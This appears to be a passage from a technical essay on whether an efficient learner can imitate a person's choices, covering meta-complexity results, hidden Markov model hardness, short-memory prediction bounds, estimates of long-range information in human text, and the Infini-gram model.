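Hirahara and Nanashima proved that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient learner can produce a generator for any source whose program is fast and has very low depth. The program can be long, and its depth is low with high probability if an efficient random process created it. A person's habits might qualify if upbringing and experience count as such a process, but we don't know whether they do.

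A newer proof by Hirahara and Nanashima covers every source that has a fast program, whatever its depth, under the stronger assumption that an efficient algorithm can estimate time-bounded complexity. The method divides the record into blocks and gives the finished blocks to the randomly chosen programs as input, so the programs only have to reproduce the beginning of the current block. Although the whole record may be deep, the average block adds little depth to what came before. This makes the computation feasible but adds some loss to each block. For example, an extra loss of 30 bits on a block of 3,000 symbols is 0.01 bits per symbol.

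This proof requires far more data than Solomonoff's original method. Suppose the source has an s-bit description and predictions should be within 0.1 of the true probabilities at 90% of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the proof needs about 10¹¹·s binary symbols, compared with 1,000·s for a learner with unlimited time. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (Hiroka, Hsieh and Shirakawa, 2026) proves that even unlimited computing can't reduce the second figure by more than a constant factor for the hardest sources. If s is ten million, the second figure is ten billion binary decisions, which would take a person about 270,000 years at 100 a day. A learner with no better prior knowledge of the person might therefore run out of data before cryptography mattered.

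### Sources that are efficiently predictable

Hirahara and Nanashima characterize which individual sources an efficient algorithm can predict to a fixed accuracy, and their result holds whether or not one-way functions exist. They divide the source's output into blocks whose length grows only as the logarithm of the output's length. For each block, they measure the length of the shortest fast program that reads the earlier blocks and prints this one. Efficient prediction is possible exactly when these program lengths add up to little more than the source's entropy, apart from a small allowance per block.

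The supervisor with the secret key fails this condition. The key is longer than a block, so including it doesn't make the program shorter, and working it out from earlier decisions takes too long. The shortest fast program therefore has to list the block's decisions, even though earlier decisions determine them. A supervisor who sends back one report in five at random passes, because the entropy already accounts for the randomness. A supervisor whose habits a fast program can extract from earlier decisions also passes.

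High accuracy still takes a very long time. For predictions within ε of the true probabilities, the running time is n to a power of order 1/ε. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is around 10³⁰ steps, taking the constant in the exponent to be 1.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* applies this view to language models, treating each token as a short block. A model with low log loss compresses text well, but good overall compression doesn't guarantee that every prediction is accurate. The theory also doesn't yet provide guarantees for any particular language model.

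### Hidden Markov models

Very simple sources can be infeasible to learn. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes at random, and each visible symbol depends on the current state. A two-state model could describe a supervisor with strict and lenient moods.

In 2005, Elchanan Mossel and Sébastien Roch showed that learning hidden Markov models in general is at least as hard as a problem called noisy parity. The connection works as follows:

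1. Choose a secret subset of the numbers from 1 to 100.
2. In each round, print 100 random bits. Then print a 1 if the number of 1s in the secret positions is odd, and a 0 if it is even. Flip this last bit with probability 0.1.
3. A hidden Markov model can do this with about 400 states, because it only has to remember its position, the latest bit and whether the count so far is odd or even.

Without the random flips, solving a system of linear equations would reveal the subset after slightly more than 100 rounds. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works when the flips are included, and cryptographers have based encryption schemes on the assumption that none exists.

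A predictor that has the subset loses an average of 0.47 bits on the last bit of each round, while one with no information about it loses one bit. The difference is only 0.005 bits per symbol over the whole round, so failing to learn the subset would barely affect average log loss. The failure would still matter for imitation if the last bit were an important decision and the other 100 described the situation.

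Han, Jiang and Wu (2024), in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, measure how much limits on computation increase prediction error. With fixed numbers of states and symbols, the lowest possible error in predicting the next symbol after n observations is of order (log n)/n in KL divergence. Their algorithm achieves this in polynomial time, but the exponent of the running time grows with the square of the number of states. When there are many states, their efficient method has an error of order 1/log n, multiplied by the logarithms of the numbers of states and symbols. At that rate, increasing the data from a million symbols to a trillion only halves the error.

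Han and colleagues show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do much better once the number of states grows slightly faster than log n. If the number of possible symbols grows as a power of n, an efficient predictor's error can fail to go to zero even when the number of states is fixed. Another lower bound for hidden Markov models relies on random constraint problems.

In the quantum version, Hiroka and colleagues show that universal prediction of quantum sources is infeasible on average if there are one-way puzzles, a quantum counterpart of one-way functions.

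### Are people among the hard sources?

These theorems show that no efficient method works for every source in a class, or for typical sources that an efficient process generates with a hidden secret. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* notes that the success of machine learning is compatible with these results, because practical methods exploit regularities in natural data and don't have to work for every possible source.

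People sometimes produce cryptographic text, which can be easy to imitate from the start but infeasible to continue partway through. For example, someone might publish the hash of a password, computed with a function designed to be hard to invert, and type the password the next day. An imitator that takes over before the hash appears can choose its own password and publish the hash of that, but one that takes over after the hash is published can't produce the matching password.

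Such cases are weak evidence that human choices in general are hard to learn. Computers calculate nearly all the hashes and signatures that people use, and few people could carry out a modern cipher in their heads. An imitator that receives the computer's output as an observation only has to copy it, and an imitator with the same software and keys can calculate new hashes and signatures itself. A brain might still follow patterns that nobody designed but that are infeasible to learn, though there seems to be no evidence either way.

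Ordinary skills may be a larger obstacle than secrets. Anyone can check a solved sudoku, so an imitator of someone who solves sudokus has to solve them too. A program that generates both the puzzle and the solution can choose the solution first and derive the puzzle from it, but an imitator that receives the puzzle from someone else cannot. When people can check a task's results more easily than they can produce them, an imitator needs roughly the same skill as the person it imitates in order to pass as them.

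### Imitation that no feasible test can detect

It may be enough that no observer with limited computing power can tell an imitator's behavior from the person's, even if their distributions differ. An imitator of the supervisor with the secret key meets this standard by flipping a coin for each report. It makes the wrong decision half the time, but nobody without the key can detect this from the reports and decisions.

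If this standard is enough, pseudorandom functions don't rule out imitation. A standard method can also make an imitator pass any fixed list of tests. Each test gives a score between 0 and 1 to a report and the decision made on it. If the person's average score on one test is 0.05 higher than the imitator's, multiplying the imitator's probability for each decision by e^(0.2·score) and rescaling the results to add up to 1 lowers its average log loss by at least 0.005 nats. An imitator that starts by giving approval a probability of 1/2 is at most 0.69 nats above the lowest possible loss. After at most 138 corrections, the average scores therefore differ by less than 0.05 on every test on the list.

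This argument assumes the developer can measure the average scores accurately. It covers only single decisions in situations the person would have faced, not situations that the imitator's own mistakes create. It also needs a list of tests. A test that contains the supervisor's key is fast and would expose the coin flips immediately, but no efficient search can find such a test if the function is secure.

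The standard isn't enough when something outside the tests depends on the exact decisions. An auditor who has the key might use the supervisor's decisions as secret signals about which reports to inspect. Or the decisions might look random but track real signs of fraud, so the imitator's errors would show up in the accounts months later. Developers can include some later consequences in their tests, but they can't anticipate all of them.

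Anyone who needs the person's exact probabilities therefore has to assume that the person is efficiently predictable. A long record of the person's choices can support this assumption but can't confirm it. If one-way functions exist, no efficient test can always distinguish random choices from choices that follow a pattern that is infeasible to find.

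## How well do variable-order Markov models predict long human text?

Text is the longest record most people leave of their choices. The regret bound for context tree weighting (CTW) guarantees a loss close to that of the best small tree, but it doesn't guarantee that any small tree predicts text well. How well a small tree can predict depends on how much information the distant past of a text contains about what comes next. In human text this information seems to keep growing with length, so each improvement in accuracy needs a much longer context than the last.

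### When a short window is enough

The mutual information between a sequence's past and future is the number of bits by which knowing the past reduces the best possible expected loss on the future. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves that if this quantity is I bits, a predictor that uses only the last I/ε symbols can come within ε bits per symbol, on average, of one that uses the source's true distribution and the whole past. The predictor with the short window needs the right probabilities for every possible window.

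The proof has four steps, where k is the length of the window:

1. Divide the sequence into blocks of k symbols. Everything before a block gives at most I bits of information about the symbols in it.
2. By the chain rule, this information is a sum with one term per symbol. Each term is the amount by which the text before the block improves the prediction of that symbol, once the earlier symbols in the block are known.
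3. The window always covers the earlier symbols in the block, because the block is only k symbols long. The loss from not seeing further back is therefore at most that symbol's term.
4. The losses in a block add up to at most I bits, or I/k per symbol. Setting k = I/ε gives ε.

Whenever a predictor that sees only the last k symbols makes a large error, the symbol it failed to predict carries information about the text before that window, and that symbol stays in the window for the next k steps.

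If a hidden Markov model with n states generates the data, I is at most log₂ n. A supervisor who switches at random between a strict and a lenient mood has two states, so I is at most 1 bit. A window of ten decisions therefore brings the average error down to at most 0.1 bits, however long the moods last. But with an error of 0.1 bits, the predicted probability of a rejection can still be off by about 0.19. Reducing that to about 0.06 requires an error of 0.01 bits, which takes a window of 100 decisions.

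In general, no shorter window is enough. Suppose a source prints 990 random bits, repeats the first ten of them, and starts again with new random bits. The past and future share at most ten bits of information, so by the theorem, a window of 1,000 bits is enough to get within 0.01 bits per symbol of the best possible prediction. A window shorter than 990 bits can't predict any of the ten repeated bits in every 1,000, so it loses exactly 0.01 bits per symbol on average.

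### What the average hides

Sharan and colleagues point out that their theorem is partly bad news. A predictor with no long-term memory can have a low average error, so a low average error is no evidence of long-term memory.

Suppose the supervisor warns an author in January that the next late report will be rejected, and only one of the following 1,000 decisions depends on this warning. A predictor whose context no longer includes the warning gives the rejection its usual probability of 0.2, so its log loss on that decision is 2.32 bits. Averaged over all 1,000 decisions, this adds only 0.0023 bits per decision, too little to notice in most tests. But an imitator that sampled from this predictor would accept the late report four times out of five, despite the warning.

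As a remedy, Sharan and colleagues suggest scoring a predictor only at selected steps, as a reading comprehension test does, or giving more weight to uncommon words. However, they suspect that a version of their theorem would also hold for some reweighted scores.

### The number of contexts

The theorem assumes that the predictor knows the right probabilities for each window, and learning them by counting takes an enormous amount of text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 3×10²³ possible contexts of length five, so a corpus of five trillion tokens has one token for every 60 billion contexts. There are far fewer contexts when predicting characters, but their number still grows quickly with length. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) counts about 45 different characters in its texts, which give four million possible contexts of length four and eight billion of length six,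 the longest it uses.

Most of these contexts never occur in real text, so one might hope for a method that needs far less data than counting. Sharan and colleagues show that no efficient method can succeed on every source, assuming that a certain kind of random constraint problem is hard. They construct a source as follows:

1. Give each of many variables a hidden value, true or false. The alphabet has one symbol for each variable and one for its negation, so every symbol is secretly true or false.
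2. In each round, print some symbols at random.
3. Then print several bits, each of which reveals whether the number of true symbols in a particular part of the round is odd or even. In a small share of rounds, print random bits instead.

Anyone who knows the hidden values can predict the bits in the third step almost perfectly. According to the conjecture, an efficient algorithm without those values can't distinguish the bits from coin flips until it has seen a huge number of rounds. The source prints several bits per round because nobody can predict the random symbols, so missing a single bit would barely change the average.

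For a hidden Markov model with n states and an alphabet of d symbols, the number of observations an efficient learner needs may be d raised to a power of order (log n)/ε. This is about as many as counting every window takes. With unlimited computing time, on the order of n² + nd observations would be enough for any fixed accuracy. For small alphabets, a similar result follows from the noisy parity problem.

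Human text may not be one of the hard sources, and neural networks seem to avoid the worst of the problem. A model that counts every context needs 50,000 times as much data to lengthen its window by one token. By contrast, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) makes two assumptions about how dependence in text fades with distance, and derives from them that the context a network can use grows as a power of the amount of training data.

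### How shared information grows in human text

Claude Shannon published the first measurements in 1951. He asked people to guess the next letter of an English text after seeing up to 100 letters, and concluded that the uncertainty would level off. In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg reinterpreted the same data. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011), he saw about a dozen points on a roughly straight line and conjectured that the entropy of a text of n characters grows in proportion to √n.

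The modern, weaker version of the conjecture is that two neighboring passages of length C share an amount of information proportional to C raised to some power β between 0 and 1. For a source with a fixed number of parameters, the shared information grows only as the logarithm of C. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, notes that no finite-state source satisfies the conjecture.

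Researchers have estimated β in several ways:

| Method | Amount of text | Estimate of β |
|---|---|---|
| Hilberg's reading of Shannon's data, 1990 | up to 100 characters | 0.5 |
| Lempel–Ziv compression, 2015 | millions of tokens | about 0.95 |
| PPM compression, 2016 | corpora of billions of tokens | about 0.8 |
| Language models, 2025 | passages of a few thousand characters | 0.57 to 0.76 |

The two estimates from compression are the least reliable. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) reports that Lempel–Ziv compression suggests a power law even for sources with a fixed number of parameters, where the true growth is logarithmic. A code based on the switch distribution distinguishes power-law from logarithmic growth, and it gives a power law for human text. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports that the PPM estimate tracks how a compressor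 with a short, fixed context improves as it sees more data, not how much a longer context helps.

Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues made the 2025 estimates in *L²M*. They used a language model with 405 billion parameters to score the second half of a passage with and without the first half, and estimated the information the two halves share from the difference in loss. The passages came from Wikipedia and pre-1919 books. The model's errors affect both scores, and Chen and colleagues think their method underestimates β.

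Lufkin and colleagues extended such measurements to long documents with four openly available models. They also found that the reduction in loss from each doubling of the context shrinks by a constant factor, and this held at every length they measured.

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that language models' loss per character on web pages and Wikipedia keeps falling as the context grows to about 10,000 characters, the longest tested. On poetry it seemed to level off. If each character depended directly on only the last 1,000, context beyond that would not help. However, the gains from such long contexts are small and appear late in training.

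If shared information keeps growing as a power law, I is infinite for an endless text, and the theorem about short windows gives no finite window. The formulas of Lufkin and colleagues still show that a predictor with a window of length C would have an extra error proportional to C raised to the power −(1 − β). Doubling the window halves the theorem's bound, but halving this error would take a window 5 times as long if β is 0.57, and 18 times as long if β is 0.76.

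### Facts, topics and counts

Long memory doesn't require complicated grammar. Dębowski describes a toy source, the Santa Fe process, in which every token contains the number of a fact and whether that fact is true. The source picks facts at random, some far more often than others, and a fact's truth value never changes. That value adds one bit of surprise the first time the fact comes up and none afterwards. This alone makes shared information grow as a power law.

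A predictor with fixed probabilities and a short window loses a full bit whenever a fact returns after leaving the window. CTW does better because it keeps counting as it reads, and the counts serve as a memory in addition to the window. If "true" has followed "fact 17" once, CTW's estimator at that context gives "true" a probability of 3/4 the next time, however long ago the first mention was, which reduces the loss at this context from one bit to 0.42 bits.

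An article tends to repeat its own names and phrases, which probably explains why token counts from the document itself helped Tacconelli's compressor so much. These counts can't help when the article restates a fact in different words, because the context is then a different string.

Another possibility is that distant text mostly reveals something that holds for the whole document, such as its topic or author. A Bayes mixture can learn this through its weights. Scheibner and colleagues consider this explanation but note that, because the loss hasn't leveled off, it would require the text to be surprisingly predictable once the topic is known, at less than half a bit per character.

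Chen and colleagues prove that a model can't capture more of the information shared between earlier and later text than fits in its memory of the earlier text. A window of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 holds at most 78 bits. Networks that compress the past into a state of fixed size have a larger but still fixed limit, while the memory of a standard transformer grows with the text. Chen and colleagues trained both kinds on 4,096-token sequences from books. A transformer with 125 million parameters and a fixed-state network with 130 million did about equally well near the beginning of a sequence, but the transformer did better later on.

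### Better ways to combine contexts

Like CTW, several other compressors predict from counts of what followed each recent context, but they combine the counts differently. Prediction by partial matching (PPM) starts from the longest context it has seen before. It reserves some probability for symbols that have never followed this context and distributes that share according to the next shorter context, and so on. The sequence memoizer, which Frank Wood and colleagues published in 2009, is a Bayesian version of this idea with no limit on context length. It pulls the estimate for each context toward the estimate for the next shorter one, most strongly where there are few data.

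PAQ and a similar compressor, cmix, combine context models with many other kinds of model, so a good score for either is weak evidence about how well Markov models predict text.

Comparing any of these with a language model also requires deciding whether to include the model's size. A compressor that starts with empty counts is a small program, so its size hardly matters. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Tacconelli's 2026 figure of 0.897 bits per byte for a megabyte of Wikipedia must exclude the model, because it corresponds to a compressed file of about 112 kilobytes, while the model's 135 million parameters would fill hundreds of megabytes.

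When a compressed file is sent to someone who doesn't have the model, the model's size has to count toward the total. An imitator doesn't need to send the model to anyone, so it is reasonable to leave its size out, as long as the model wasn't trained on the test text.

### Infini-gram

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of long contexts. Ordinary n-gram models look back only n − 1 tokens, but the paper's model, the ∞-gram, has no limit on n. It finds the longest ending of the text so far that occurs anywhere in the corpus, then predicts each possible next token in proportion to how often it followed that ending there. In one of the paper's corpora, for example, the phrase "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" occurs 42 times, always followed by "Approach".

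They indexed five trillion tokens in all. A table of counts for every context would be impossibly large, so they used a suffix array instead:

1. Treat every position in the corpus as the start of a string that runs to the end of the corpus.
2. Sort the positions by the alphabetical order of these strings.
3. All occurrences of any given phrase are now next to each other in the sorted list. Two binary searches find the first and the last, and the distance between them is the count.

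The index takes seven bytes per token, including the text itself. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, that is about 10 terabytes, compared with 28 terabytes for an ordinary table of five-token phrases. Building it took about two days on one machine with 128 processors. Counting how often a phrase of any length occurs takes about 20 milliseconds, and a full prediction takes up to 200 milliseconds.

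To measure accuracy, Liu and colleagues used 360 billion tokens from a collection called the Pile as the corpus and tested on other documents from the same collection. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5.

| Model and situation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 5-gram model, all tokens | 29% |
| ∞-gram, all tokens | 47% |
| ∞-gram, at least 15 tokens of matching context | above 75% |
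| ∞-gram, only one token ever followed the context | 75% |
| The same, at least 13 tokens of matching context | above 80% |

The median match was only six tokens long. The ∞-gram was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names, but it often failed to predict the first token of a name, which requires factual knowledge.

The ∞-gram is also badly overconfident. For more than half of all tokens, only one continuation had ever followed the matching context, so the model gave that continuation a probability of 1. About a quarter of these predictions were wrong. Each error makes the model's log loss infinite, so a Bayes mixture would permanently set the model's weight to 0 after the first error.

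### Mixing counts with neural models

Liu and colleagues instead averaged the ∞-gram with a neural language model, using one fixed weight for contexts with a single known continuation and another for the rest. The neural model always has some weight, so the loss stays finite. But the total regret has no limit, because the mixture can lose a little on every token. With a weight of 0.2 on the ∞-gram, the mixture loses 0.32 bits more than the neural model on each token to which the ∞-gram assigns zero probability.

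On average the mixture gained far more than it lost. The table gives perplexity per token (lower is better) on test documents from the Pile and converts the difference into bits. GPT-2 and GPT-J split text into tokens differently from the Llama models, so their perplexities aren't comparable with Llama's.

| Neural model | Corpus for the ∞-gram | Alone | Mixed | Saving per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
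| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 360 billion tokens | 22.86 | 13.58 | 0.75 bits |
| GPT-J, 6.7 billion | 360 billion tokens | 6.51 | 5.85 | 0.15 bits |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 1.8 trillion tokens | 5.43 | 4.42 | 0.30 bits |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 1.8 trillion tokens | 4.65 | 3.95 | 0.24 bits |

The Llama model with 13 billion parameters predicted better when combined with the ∞-gram than the 70-billion-parameter model did alone. GPT-J also improved, although it had already trained on the Pile. The ∞-gram correctly predicted more than 20% of the actual next tokens to which the largest Llama model gave a very low probability.

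Some of this gain may come from copied text. Liu and colleagues removed a document from the corpus if at least 80% of its 13-token phrases occurred in the test data. But a document that quotes a test document in full can pass this filter if it contains enough other text. Wikipedia articles written after the corpus was collected are a stricter test. The mixture reduced the part of the perplexity above 1 on these articles by 0% to 6%, depending on the month. A more elaborate method, which chose the weight for each token based on the length and frequency of the match, raised this reduction to between 3% and 20%.

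Nearly all of the improvement came from the part of the corpus that resembled the test text. The gain was largest for a neural model trained only on public-domain text and tested on office emails. Its perplexity fell from 15.71 to 4.85. A few thousand of a person's own emails might therefore be more useful for imitating them than another trillion tokens from the web.

Some newer neural models build the lookup into the network. The last few tokens select a stored vector from a large table, and the network combines that vector with its own calculations. The network can learn to ignore a misleading match, which isn't possible with a fixed weight. However, the table no longer makes its own predictions, so the regret bounds for mixtures don't apply.

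### What happens when the model writes

An imitator has to continue from its own output, and there the ∞-gram has a peculiar defect that follows directly from its definition:

1. Suppose the longest matching ending of the text occurs at five places in the corpus. The model picks one of the tokens that followed at these places.
2. The longest matching ending is now one token longer. It occurs only at those of the five places where the chosen token came next.
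3. The number of matching places can therefore stay the same or fall, but never rise. Once a single place is left, the model copies that document word for word to its end.

An ∞-gram that had indexed the supervisor's emails would start a reply to one author and soon be reciting an old message to another.

Mixing in a neural model stops the copying, but the generated text is still poor. Liu and colleagues report from preliminary experiments that the mixture may not help with open-ended writing and can even harm it. The ∞-gram sometimes proposes a completely irrelevant token, and the neural model then continues the digression. Liu and colleagues conclude that the mixture isn't ready to replace neural language models, even though it predicts human text better than those models do alone.

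A Markov model with a fixed window doesn't get stuck in one document this way. If it has the right probabilities, every short phrase appears in its output about as often as in human text. But small errors add up over a long text. An average KL divergence of 0.01 bits per token becomes 100 bits after 10,000 tokens. A typical text of that length by the person would then be about 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely under the person's distribution as under the model's.

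Readers can notice a lack of long-range structure without computing anything. Sharan and colleagues mention *Sunspring*, a short film with a script written by a recurrent neural network. Most of its sentences make sense on their own, but there is no overall plot. The network wasn't a Markov model, but it had the same difficulty.

Liu and colleagues used the ∞-gram to compare generated text with human text. They had neural models continue documents and measured how long a stretch of text before each token also appeared in the corpus. The generated text came closest to human writing when the models sampled at random from the more likely tokens. When the models always chose the most likely token, the matches were longer than in human text, which suggests that the models were repeating their training data.

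This compares neural models with people in general, on a single statistic. It doesn't test text generated by the ∞-gram, or whether any of these models would make a particular person's choices. A direct test would have each model continue a person's correspondence from the same starting points, then check the decisions in the replies, such as whether those from the supervisor's imitator still reflect the warning from January.
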